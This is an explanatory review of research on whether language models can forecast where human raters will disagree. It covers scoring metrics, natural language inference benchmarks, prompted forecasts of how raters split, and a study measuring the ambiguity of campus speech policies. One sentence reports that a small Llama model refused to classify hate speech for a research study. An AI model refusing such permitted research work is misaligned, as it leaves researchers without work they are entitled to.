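# Why language models struggle to predict rater disagreement when asked directly

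## What rater disagreement is and how forecasts of it are scored

Rater disagreement is the spread of labels that different raters give the same item. Raters, whom most papers call "annotators", can be people or models. Researchers and companies collect labels in bulk to train language models (the systems behind chatbots), to test them, and to decide which posts stay online. They usually keep the majority label and discard the others. Sometimes, though, they need to know where raters will disagree, preferably before paying for the labels. Asking a language model which items will split the raters would be the cheapest way to find out, but models predict the splits moderately well on some tasks and barely at all on others.

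Raters agree on some items in natural language inference, a standard test of language understanding, and split on others. A rater reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". All five raters answered that the hypothesis follows. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) discusses a harder item, in which someone complains that a venue, possibly a stadium, is not large enough, then mentions that about forty thousand people once squeezed in. Three of five raters answered that the hypothesis "It doesn't hold many people" follows, and two that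 it contradicts the premise. Both answers are defensible, since the speaker plainly thinks the place is too small, but forty thousand is a lot of people.

All five raters agreed on 58% of the roughly 57,000 pairs in Bowman and colleagues' validation round, and at least three agreed on 98%. Five votes are a small sample, so a three-to-two split can be an accident of who answered, but often it is not. For the ChaosNLI dataset, introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) took items on which only three of five raters had agreed and collected a hundred new labels for each. In one item, the premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and raters judged whether it follows that the person is falling to safety. The original raters split three to two, and the new hundred split fifty-fifty.

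### Why raters disagree

Raters disagree partly because some are careless. Bowman and colleagues caught some raters guessing at random in an early batch and deleted their work. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. But carelessness can't explain all the disagreement. Nie and colleagues mixed in items with near-unanimous answers, blocked raters whose accuracy on them fell below 75%, and still found large disagreements on many of the remaining items.

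Jiang and de Marneffe sort the other causes by whether they arise in the sentence, the instructions or the rater. Raters can disagree about the stadium item because "many" has no fixed threshold. Another of their items pairs the premise "What changed?" with the hypothesis "Nothing changed". Asking what changed implies that something did, so the hypothesis looks like a contradiction. A stricter reader would choose "neither" because a question doesn't assert that anything changed. Of a hundred raters, 76 chose "neither", 20 "contradiction" and 4 "follows".

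Raters can disagree because their instructions don't cover a case. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "Berlin decided", in which a rater might mark Berlin as a place or as an organisation unless the guidelines specify which. Raters can also disagree because the text leaves out information they need. Whether a post with a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, and the rater may have no way of knowing.

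Differences in raters' values can also cause disagreement. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, quote a comment that objects to men who call their girlfriends derogatory names. On a scale from 0 (not offensive) to 2 (offensive), three raters gave it 0 and two gave it 2. Presumably some reacted to the words and others to the writer's point. Who the raters are matters more for some tasks than for others. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does, while demographic traits explain little on tasks such as judging how similar two words are.

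Taste also divides raters when they compare chatbot answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why raters disagreed in two datasets of such comparisons. The most frequent reason was length, which played a part in 38% of disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other. For example, two chatbot answers to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Errors in the answers, which some raters miss or forgive, played a part in 14% and 24% of disagreements.

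*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends a different response to each cause: retraining or filtering out raters who ignore the instructions, rewriting instructions that leave the label open, and changing the pool of raters when the wrong people are judging. Any of these causes can produce a three-to-two vote, so even a perfect forecast of the vote would not identify the cause. But the cause does affect what anyone can forecast. Xu and Jurgens distinguish systematic variation, which has a structure that a model could learn, from random variation, which has none.

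### Who needs to foresee it

Labelling projects have mostly financial reasons to forecast disagreement. Zhang and Çöltekin point out that contested items need more raters to bring out the range of views, while clear items need fewer. A project that could tell them apart in advance could divide its budget accordingly.

People who write rules have a different worry, which is that a law or policy that readers apply in conflicting ways leaves citizens unsure what it allows and lets officials enforce it selectively. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, add that some looseness lets a rule adapt to new circumstances. Online platforms face the problem when they moderate posts. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, describes moderation as compressing a graded and disputed judgment into two actions, leaving a post up or taking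 it down. A platform that could identify the disputed posts could send them to human reviewers.

Rater disagreement also matters to developers of language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's preferences between answers. Typically, a separate reward model learns from those preferences to score answers, and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters had split as when they had agreed. A language model trained on such scores learns to write the answers that one group of raters prefers, even when other raters disagree.

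### Shares, variances and three scores

The label share, *p*, is the proportion of raters who give an item a particular label. For the label "follows", *p* is 3/5 = 0.6 on the stadium item and 5/5 = 1.0 on the soccer item. The variance of the labels is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the stadium item and 1.0 × 0 = 0 for the soccer item. The variance is highest, at 0.25, when raters split evenly. Dong and colleagues multiply it by four so that an even split scores 1.

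With more than two labels, researchers can treat each label as its own yes-or-no question. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) does this for emotions and averages the variances over the labels. On a graded scale, researchers can use the ordinary variance of the scores, which is 1.2 for the ratings 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2 from the offensiveness example.

A forecast gives a predicted share for each item, and therefore a predicted variance. Suppose three items have observed shares of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and a forecaster predicts 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0.

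*Variance correlation* (VarCorr) is the correlation, across items, between predicted and observed variance. The observed variances are 0.24, 0.16 and 0, and the predicted variances are 0.21, 0.09 and 0, so VarCorr is 0.96. Higher is better, and the maximum is 1.

*Distribution error* is the average absolute gap between predicted and observed shares. Here the gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the error is about 0.07. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses both scores and calls this one DistAlign, which is confusing because lower values are better.

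*Jensen-Shannon distance* compares whole distributions and copes with any number of labels. Its formula, for an observed distribution P and a predicted one Q, is

√(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)),

where M is the midpoint between P and Q, and KL(P‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over labels of P × log(P/M). With logarithms to base 2 the distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common. Take an observed split of 60/40 and a forecast of 100/0. The midpoint is 80/20, the two divergences are 0.15 and 0.32, their average is 0.24, and the square root gives a distance of 0.49. A forecast of 70/30 for the same item would be only 0.09 away.

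None of these scores measures the same thing as accuracy on the majority label. Consider a forecast of 1.0 for both the stadium and soccer items, whose observed shares are 0.6 and 1.0. It gets both majority labels right but misses all the disagreement, since the predicted variance is 0 for both items and the observed variances are 0.24 and 0. The distribution error is (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2, and the variance correlation is undefined because the predicted variances are identical. Accuracy and distribution error also diverged when Nie and colleagues compared nine real models on ChaosNLI. On two of the three test sets, the least accurate model also had the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human shares.

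### Confidence, spread and forecast

Three numbers that a model can supply are easy to mistake for one another.

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer being right. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) obtains this by showing the model a question with its answer and asking for the probability that the answer is correct. Self-consistency measures how much the model's own answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. If nine out of ten answers match, its self-consistency is 0.9. Predicting rater disagreement instead requires a forecast of how *others* will divide.

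Suppose 60% of people choose a label and a model is certain of that label. If the majority label counts as the correct answer, the model is right and fully confident, so its calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) is zero. But as a forecast of how people split, its 100% is 40 percentage points too high and leaves out the minority. Ni and colleagues use this case to argue that giving calibrated confidence in the majority label and predicting the human split are separate abilities.

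The standard calibration measure can also penalize a forecaster for predicting human disagreement correctly. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, scored a hypothetical forecaster that reproduces the human shares exactly on every item. It always picks the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its top share on disputed items is well below 1. The measure counts this gap as error, so the forecaster could improve its score only by misreporting the human shares. Its error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier.

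Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not fix the problem, because its answers can stay consistent even when people disagree. Yadav audited a commercial moderation model on 142,658 online comments. When the model put the probability that a comment was toxic at 0.97, on average only 49% of raters had called it toxic. Its confidence had almost no correlation with how much the raters disagreed (−0.04), and when Yadav repeated the questions five times, its answers hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.009 per item. The model's confidence was still the better guide to which automatic decisions would turn out badly.

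Model raters also agree with themselves more often than with each other. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that individual models repeated their own verdicts 86% of the time, while different models agreed only 76% of the time. Dong and colleagues make a similar distinction for people, separating readers who cannot decide how a rule applies from readers who have decided but contradict one another. Their score reaches its maximum of 1 if every reader thinks the rule is equally likely to permit or forbid something, and also if half are sure the rule permits it and half are sure the rule forbids it.

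The most obvious way to get a forecast is direct prompting: asking a model in words how raters will divide on an item, with no training on disagreement data. For hate speech, Ni and colleagues gave the model a definition and a post, told it that ambiguous wording or context might divide raters, and asked what share of them would call the post hate speech. The reply is a single number such as 0.3, the stated share. (Researchers can also derive a distribution from repeated answers or from the probabilities a model gives to its next word.)

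A model's forecast may depend on how it was trained and whether it writes out its reasoning before answering, which is called chain of thought. The kinds of training at issue include RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Before their experiments, Ni and colleagues considered that written reasoning might help a model weigh different opinions, but that training on problems with one correct answer might leave it poorly suited to questions that have several.

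### Level and ranking

A forecaster can misjudge the overall amount of disagreement, or estimate that amount well but assign it to the wrong items. These two errors affect the scores very differently. The table below shows four invented forecasts for the three items with observed shares of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The average variance of these items is 0.13, and all four forecasts get every majority label right.

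| Predicted shares | Average predicted variance | Variance correlation | Distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0 | undefined | 0.20 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.16 | undefined | 0.13 |
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.13 | −0.93 | 0.27 |
| 0.9, 0.95, 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

Predicting 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0 ranks the items correctly from most to least disputed, but predicts only about a third of the disagreement. Predicting 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 gets the overall level of disagreement exactly right but reverses the order. The flat forecast of 0.8 has the lowest distribution error in the table, even though it doesn't distinguish between items. A low distribution error is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict disagreement, unless it is also lower than the error of a constant guess.

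Variance correlation also misses some errors. Shares of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same variance, so a forecaster can score perfectly even when they expect most raters to reject a label that most of them accept. This is one reason Ni and colleagues report both measures.

In real data, too, models can get much better at predicting the amount of disagreement while hardly improving at ranking items by it. Zhang and Çöltekin trained small models to predict the variance of toxicity ratings on a five-point scale. Training on the variance itself, instead of on a yes-or-no version of the ratings, cut the average squared error from 2.2 to 1.0 but raised the rank correlation between predicted and observed variance only from 0.29 to 0.31. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes the same problem with confidence. A model's average confidence can match its accuracy even if its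 confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Whether errors in ranking or in level matter more depends on how the forecasts are used. A labelling project that sends its most disputed items to extra raters needs an accurate ranking, but can tolerate forecasts that are all too low. A platform estimating how many human reviewers to hire needs an accurate level of disagreement. So does a rule-writer reading the forecast for a single clause, because there are no other forecasts to rank it against.

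## Benchmark tests on text labelled by several people

Early comparisons between model and human splits used natural language inference, the task in the stadium and soccer examples. Nie and colleagues collected a hundred labels per item and found that five labels often misrepresent how people divide. In one item, a woman in a tan top and jeans sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original raters said the hypothesis follows, but 93 of the hundred new raters chose "neither", presumably because headphones can be silent. With the new labels, the majority answer changed on 25% of the disputed items from Bowman and colleagues' corpus and 32% of those from MNLI, a later collection that covers speech and several kinds of writing.

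They then tested nine models from 2018–2020 (BERT and its relatives), all trained on about 900,000 sentence pairs with one label each. They treated the probabilities a model gave the three labels as its forecast of the share of people who chose each one. For comparison, they scored a forecast of one third for each label, and had a second group of a hundred people label 200 items from each set. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance from the original hundred raters' label shares, where lower is better.

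| Forecast | Items from Bowman and colleagues' corpus | Items from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| A second group of people | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Best of the nine models | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Equal shares for every label | 0.38 | 0.30 |

On the MNLI items, none of the nine models beat a forecast that ignores the item. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because they had been trained only to pick one label. Nie and colleagues had also deliberately chosen items on which the original raters split, which favours a forecast that gives every label the same probability.

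Larger models did no better at first. Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, ran the same items through nine models that could follow written instructions. The largest included text-davinci-003, a 2022 version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its distances were 0.35 and 0.37, worse than all nine older, much smaller models. On most items it put nearly all its probability on a single label.

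But Lee and colleagues asked the models for a label, then inferred a forecast from repeated answers or from the probabilities behind a single answer. As Ni and colleagues later objected, they had not told the models to consider that raters might disagree. A model that answers "neither" with near certainty may just be following the prompt.

Lee and colleagues also picked out the hundred items that had divided people most. The closest model on these was Stable Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot, with a distance of 0.19 against 0.44 for text-davinci-003. Yet its accuracy on the full sets was close to chance, at 34% on the items from Bowman and colleagues' corpus, where guessing would score 33%. Lee and colleagues called its good score on the divisive items a coincidence. A simpler explanation is that Stable Vicuna spread its probability widely on nearly every item, and any model that does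 this will do well on items where people are known to have split.

Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, before any training on human preferences, in *Lost in Inference*. These models came closer to the human shares than both the 2020 models and the equal-shares forecast, and larger models came closer than smaller ones. All of them were still much further from the human raters than a second group of people was. Madaan and colleagues also read 40 of the largest model's mistakes on MNLI and found some room for interpretation in every one. One item pairs the premise "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit" with the hypothesis that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The model's answer, "neither", was counted as an error, although 31 of 100 people also chose it.

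### Asking models for the split

Ni and colleagues released the first version of their study in June 2025 and published it in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. It differs from the earlier work mainly in that they told the models raters might disagree and asked directly how the raters would split.

Ni and colleagues used five datasets drawn from three kinds of text. One contains hate-speech posts from Gab, a social network. Three come from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that raters had tagged with emotions. The researchers turned these tags into three separate yes-or-no questions, about whether a comment expresses a positive emotion, a negative one, or an ambiguous one such as surprise or confusion. The fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, has pairs of chatbot answers, and raters chose the more helpful answer in each pair. They kept only items with at least four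 raters, because with three raters a single wrong click can look like a disagreement.

They drew two sets of items from each dataset. One is a random sample of 1,000 items, including many on which all raters agreed. The other has 200 items on which at least two raters dissented and the minority cast between a third and a half of the votes.

For hate speech, the prompt included the guidelines that the human raters had probably seen. These guidelines count attacks on people's dignity, calls for violence, and vulgar or offensive language as hate speech, even if the language targets no one. A stray swear word can therefore qualify, which leaves raters much room to disagree. The prompt also told the models to consider the cultural, social and linguistic context of the post. The models received no information about who the raters were.

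Ni and colleagues tested ten models from late 2024 and early 2025, in five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Five were chat models trained with RLHF: Tulu 3.1, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. They had planned to use Meta's own small Llama, but it refused to classify hate speech. They paired each chat model with a reasoning model from DeepSeek's R1 series that shared its base. The chat models answered once directly and once after writing out their reasoning, so together with the reasoning models' answers, each item received fifteen forecasts. Another fifteen came from prompts that included five worked examples. The scores below are for stated shares, because forecasts inferred from repeated answers did worse.

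### How well the forecasts rank items

The next table gives the variance correlations on the random samples, without worked examples. The averages are over all fifteen forecasts.

| Task | Lowest | Average | Best | Model with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.46 | Qwen2.5 32B |
| Negative emotion | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.44 | Qwen2.5 32B |
| Positive emotion | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.27 | R1-series Llama 70B |
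| Chatbot preference | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.23 | DeepSeek-V3 with written reasoning |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.18 | DeepSeek-V3 with written reasoning |

With 1,000 items, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.06 in either direction. The lowest scores on chatbot preference and ambiguous emotion are therefore indistinguishable from zero, but every average and every best score is above that range. The models' predictions therefore contain some information about where people will disagree, though very little on some tasks.

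The best scores somewhat overstate the performance a user can expect, because each is the highest of fifteen, chosen after the results were known. No model came first on every task. DeepSeek-V3 with written reasoning came first on chatbot preference and ambiguous emotion, but scored 0.25 on negative emotion, below the average. Qwen2.5 32B came first on negative emotion but scored only 0.10 on ambiguous emotion. A team that has no labels yet can't tell which model will suit its task, and should expect a score nearer the average. Worked examples would not have solved this problem, since none of the forecasts that used them beat the best score in the table.

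Disagreement about hate speech may be easier to predict partly because most posts are probably harmless. The share of raters who label a post as hate speech would then mostly lie between 0 and 0.5, where variance rises with the share. A model that only estimates how offensive a post looks will therefore also rank posts by disagreement, without any separate idea of what divides people. This does not work for comparisons of chatbot answers, because raters may favor either answer, and knowing that one is better does not reveal how many raters will prefer the other.

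To see how useful a correlation of this size is, suppose a team has 1,000 items, can afford extra raters for 200 of them, and wants to pick the 200 most disputed. Choosing at random would find about 40 of those. The table below estimates how many a forecast would find. The figures are rough because they assume that predicted and observed variances follow a joint normal distribution, which isn't true of real votes from a handful of raters.

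| Variance correlation | Where it comes from | Most disputed items found, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Choosing at random | 40 |
| 0.11 | Average on ambiguous emotion | 49 |
| 0.23 | Best on chatbot preference | 60 |
| 0.37 | Average on hate speech | 73 |
| 0.46 | Best on hate speech | 83 |

On hate speech, assigning the extra raters by a good forecast finds roughly twice as many of the most disputed posts as assigning them at random, but still misses more than half. On ambiguous emotion, the average forecast finds nine more items than random selection. Even that gain could be worthwhile, because forecasts are cheap. Ni and colleagues paid about $40 for all their queries to the two largest models, or roughly a tenth of a cent per forecast. But it would be a mistake to use the forecast to decide which items get only one rater, because many disputed items would be among them.

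Even models trained on disagreement data predict it only modestly well. Small models that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned on rater labels beat the best prompted score on four of the five datasets, all except chatbot preference. Zhang and Çöltekin's trained models, tested on graded ratings of other texts, reached rank correlations of about 0.3 to 0.45 with the variance in human ratings. They separated items with near-perfect agreement from the rest, but barely distinguished moderately disputed items from highly disputed ones. The comparison is loose because the data and the correlation measure differ, but it suggests that 0.46 is a respectable score for a model with no such training.

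### Comparing the models with a constant guess

Ni and colleagues tested whether the forecasts have the right level by measuring the models' distribution error on the 200 high-disagreement items. They did not report the error of a constant forecast, but their selection rule is enough to work out a limit on that error.

The minority share on every item is between 1/3 and 1/2, so the observed share *p* of either label is between 1/3 and 2/3. Someone who forecasts 0.5 every time, without reading the items, is therefore wrong by at most

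|*p* − 0.5| ≤ 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 ≈ 0.167

on any item. The actual average must be lower unless every item sits at the edge of the range. A three-to-two vote costs the constant forecast only 0.1, and an even split costs it nothing.

The models did worse than the constant forecast, whose error is at most 0.167. For each dataset and each way of prompting, their average error over the five model sizes was between 0.19 and 0.29. Of the 150 individual results, including those with worked examples, only five were below 0.167. Four of these were on ambiguous emotion, the task on which the same models were worst at ranking, and the other was on negative emotion. The lowest error was 0.156, from one of the smallest models, and the constant forecast's actual error may be lower than that.

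The most likely reason is that the models forecast splits that are too lopsided. In a three-to-two vote, the majority label has a share of 60%, so a model that is wrong by 0.25 must have forecast either 85% or 35% for that label. Both forecasts are more lopsided than the vote, and the second also gets the majority wrong. When Ni and colleagues read individual forecasts for the Gab posts, they found that DeepSeek-R1 typically predicted that all raters would call a post harmless if it had no slurs, profanity or offensive language. A platform that used such forecasts to estimate how many disputed posts it would have to review would probably hire too few reviewers.

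The constant forecast has an unfair advantage in this comparison because the test excludes items on which people agree, and the models were not told this. On a post that all raters consider harmless, a forecast of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5. A model that loses to the constant forecast here would therefore not necessarily lose to it on ordinary data. The same kind of selection helped Stable Vicuna in Lee and colleagues' test.

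The result also does not show how well models rank items by disagreement. All 200 items have variances between 0.22 and 0.25, so there is almost nothing to rank, and Ni and colleagues sensibly computed no variance correlation for this set. A model could predict a lopsided split on all 200 items and still rank them as more disputed than the undisputed items.

On the random samples, which mix agreed and disputed items, the average distribution error ranged from 0.20 for hate speech to 0.26 for ambiguous emotion. These figures are hard to interpret because Ni and colleagues give no constant forecast for these samples either, and the selection rule that set a limit above does not apply here.

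### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

All the scores above are for models from early 2025 or earlier. Several studies from 2026 test newer models, but most measure the models' own uncertainty or disagreement instead of asking them to predict rater disagreement.

The study closest in design to Ni and colleagues' is *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, by Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026). They had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models with 8 billion parameters name the emotions in 2,000 comments from GoEmotions, repeating the question 40 times per comment. They used entropy to measure how widely the answers spread over 28 categories. Entropy is zero when every answer names the same emotion and grows as the answers scatter.

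The rank correlation between the models' entropy and the human raters' was between 0.20 and 0.24 for all four models. The two newer commercial models did no better than the two small open ones, while a small model fine-tuned on the dataset scored 0.47. The four models' correlations are close to the middle of Ni and colleagues' range, but the two studies used different methods and samples. Inoshita and colleagues relied on repeated answers, the weaker method in the earlier study, and never asked for a share, which may have lowered the correlations. However, the raters agreed completely or not at all on half of the comments in their sample, compared with about a fifth in the full dataset, and including more of these extremes usually raises a correlation. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are also the small members of their families, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models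 of 2026.

Inoshita and colleagues also found a difference between level and ranking. Qwen3-8B, one of the small open models, came closest to the human distributions, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence (the square of the distance) of 0.45, against 0.56 to 0.59 for the other three. But it was hardly better than the others at identifying the comments that divided people. Inoshita and colleagues attribute its closer match to cautious answers, which somewhat overused "neutral" and avoided large errors.

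The correlation between the share of a model's answers naming an emotion and the share of raters choosing it was 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval. The models may be picking up on obvious words, since people usually express gratitude with one such as "thanks", whereas a reader often has to infer approval from context. A project that labels emotions could therefore trust a model's shares for some categories and ignore them for others.

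Newer models still tend to do worst where people disagree. In 2020, Nie and colleagues found that accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that read images together with text, and adds that high scores on the agreed items may come from surface cues such as hashtags. However, low accuracy on disputed items is weak evidence of a failing. If 52 of a hundred people choose one label and 48 choose another, a model that chooses the second is marked wrong only because the majority label is conventionally treated as correct.

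Some newer evidence is more encouraging. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) had three people answer questions about court opinions and dissents, with "Unknown/Hard to Say" as an option. The models were less certain when the three agreed less, though they were sometimes too uncertain. For most models, the most common mismatch with a human rater was the model answering "hard to say" when the person took a side.

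Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested much stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task, and labelled the texts themselves using the same written instructions they gave to 13 models. The models disagreed with one another most on the texts that also divided the three human raters. The raters knew what they hoped to find, but 165 crowd workers showed the same pattern, though less reliably.

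Nakamura and colleagues observed this disagreement after every model had labelled every text, and no model had to predict it. The distinction may matter little for a labelling project, since labels from several models are also cheap. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using these labels to choose which texts people should review and to find gaps in the labelling instructions. When they clarified one set of vague instructions, agreement rose among the people and between the people and the more capable models.

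## Experiments on rules and policies

In the benchmark tests, each forecast was about one text that raters had labelled. Disagreement about a rule is harder to predict, because readers can accept the rule's wording and still apply it differently. Models do this too. Princeton CITP's *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI* reports that models applied 56 written rules for AI systems and, for 20 of the rules, lacked consensus on most test scenarios.

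In a study released in October 2026, Dong and colleagues measured a policy's ambiguity by asking raters to apply it to concrete cases. They then tested whether models could predict the result from the policy alone.

### The DELTA score

For each case, a rater answers two yes-or-no questions: does the policy permit this, and does the policy prohibit it? Dong and colleagues combine the two answers into a number, *pᵢ*, for rater *i*. It is 1 if the rater answers that the policy permits the case and doesn't prohibit it, 0 for the opposite, and 0.5 if the rater gives both questions the same answer. If *p̄* is the average of these numbers over all raters, the score for one case is

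4*p̄*(1 − *p̄*).

A policy's score, called DELTA, is the average over its cases. The score for each case splits exactly into indecision within raters and disagreement between them:

4*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = mean of 4*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + 4 × mean of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)².

Under one policy in the study, university members are expected to treat each other with respect and civility. In one case, a professor displays a "Thin Blue Line" flag, a symbol of support for the police, on an office door. Suppose that five of ten raters answer that the policy permits the flag, three that it prohibits it, and two give both questions the same answer. Then *p̄* is (5 + 0 + 1)/10 = 0.6, and the score is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96. Indecision accounts for 0.2, because two of the ten raters are at 0.5. Disagreement accounts for the other 0.76, which is 4 × (5 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6² + 2 × 0.1²)/10.

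Indecision and disagreement may need different remedies. In a simulation in *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), interventions aimed at the source of uncertainty in each case reduced both. Treating every case the same way reduced one but increased the other.

A policy that doesn't address a case at all can get the maximum score of 1 even when the raters agree completely. For example, "The university affirms its commitment to truth" arguably neither permits nor prohibits a flag on a door. If every rater answered "no" to both questions for that reason, they would all be at 0.5 and the policy would score 1.

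### The campus speech study

Dong and colleagues wrote 20 campus speech policies, ranging from a ban on physical violence to an expectation that people behave "in a manner befitting the institution". They paraphrased 20 real controversies from databases kept by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression to use as cases. In one, a pacifist maths instructor inserted the word "nonviolently" into a mandatory loyalty oath.

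Thirty US adults, divided evenly among Republicans, independents and Democrats, judged each policy. Each person applied two policies to all 20 cases, so the study needed about 300 people. Dong and colleagues told participants to ignore their own views of the speech and the policy, and to apply the rule as a referee would. They replaced the 7% of participants who failed an attention check.

They compared the human scores with four predictors. The simplest used a dictionary of about 40,000 English words that people had rated for concreteness, on the theory that concrete language is less ambiguous.

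For two other predictors, Dong and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro directly to rate every policy from 1 to 7, then averaged the three models' ratings. In one prompt, they asked how vague the policy was. In the other, they asked how much people with different values and jobs would disagree when applying it. In this second prompt, they also told the models to imagine three or four scenarios at the policy's boundaries before rating it, and warned that phrases such as "reasonable accommodation" sound specific but mean different things to different people.

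The last predictor used simulated raters. GPT-5 wrote descriptions of 30 people with a stake in the topic, in pairs with opposing interests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, then answered the two questions in the role of each person for every policy and every case.

| Predictor | What it used | Model answers per policy | Rank correlation with the human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word concreteness | The policy's words | None | Little or none |
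| Direct ambiguity rating | The policy | 3 | Weak |
| Direct forecast of disagreement | The policy | 3 | Far below the simulated raters |
| Simulated raters | The policy, 20 cases and 30 viewpoints | 1,200 | 0.48 |

A rank correlation of 0.48 means that, for two of the policies picked at random, the simulated raters would identify the more ambiguous one roughly two times out of three. That is useful for comparing drafts of a rule, but it leaves many errors.

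The correlation is also uncertain. Dong and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling the human raters while keeping the same 20 policies and simulated answers, so the intervals reflect the choice of raters but not the choice of policies. If the policies were a random sample of campus speech rules, a correlation of 0.48 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.75. The small number of human raters per policy also adds noise.

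Some of the mismatch between simulated and human raters may come from the simulation's design. The human raters had to set their own views aside, but the prompt for the simulated raters asked what each person would answer "from their own point of view". The simulated people also don't represent any real population. When Dong and colleagues used the same method on a British debate about prisons, one of the people GPT-5 invented was a homeowner in Michigan, because the prompt hadn't mentioned Britain.

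The method needs fewer answers than the study used. With ten simulated raters and ten cases, the ranking of policies had an average correlation of 0.87 with the ranking from the full set. This shows that the simulated scores are stable, but they could still be wrong about people.

### A test designed to mislead direct ratings

Dong and colleagues also built a set of 20 policies about Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Half sound vague but should produce agreement, and half sound concrete but should divide raters into two camps.

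Two invented statements show how this can work. Both camps might agree that "Our head of state should truly be one of us" allows any Australian citizen and rules out a monarch in London, even though it sounds vague. They might disagree about "The selection method must keep party politics out of the office," although it sounds more practical. One camp might think only appointment by parliament satisfies it, because elections require party campaigns. The other might think only a popular election does, because parliament is full of party politicians.

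Thirty simulated raters applied the policies to 32 cases, and the ten policies meant to produce agreement received the ten lowest DELTA scores. Both direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order. The ambiguity rating's failure is unsurprising because it was meant to measure vagueness. The disagreement forecast's failure is more informative because its prompt included a warning against assuming that precise wording produces agreement. One of the prompt's worked examples gave a precise-sounding rule about net-zero buildings a disagreement score of 6 out of 7.

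But this test can't show how often direct ratings fail, because its designers chose policies that would expose the weakness of direct ratings. No people judged the policies, so the "correct" order comes from simulated raters, which are also models. The designers wrote each camp's reading of the disputed terms into the descriptions of these raters, so the simulation mainly had to reproduce a disagreement already in the descriptions. The models giving direct ratings did not receive those descriptions.

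Dong and colleagues also expanded the set to 20 policies from only two, one vague and one concrete, partly by rewording them. They caution that rewordings are not independent examples, so the near-reversal may be closer to one mistake repeated many times than to 20 separate mistakes.

### Do models need concrete cases?

Dong and colleagues attribute both results to the model responding to vague or rhetorical wording when it reads a policy in the abstract. People often disagree for other reasons, such as two groups understanding "party politics" differently. On this view, a model finds the dispute only when it works through particular cases from several viewpoints.

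The choice of models supports this explanation, because the direct ratings came from stronger models than the one that played the simulated raters. A lack of general ability is therefore unlikely to be why the direct ratings were worse.

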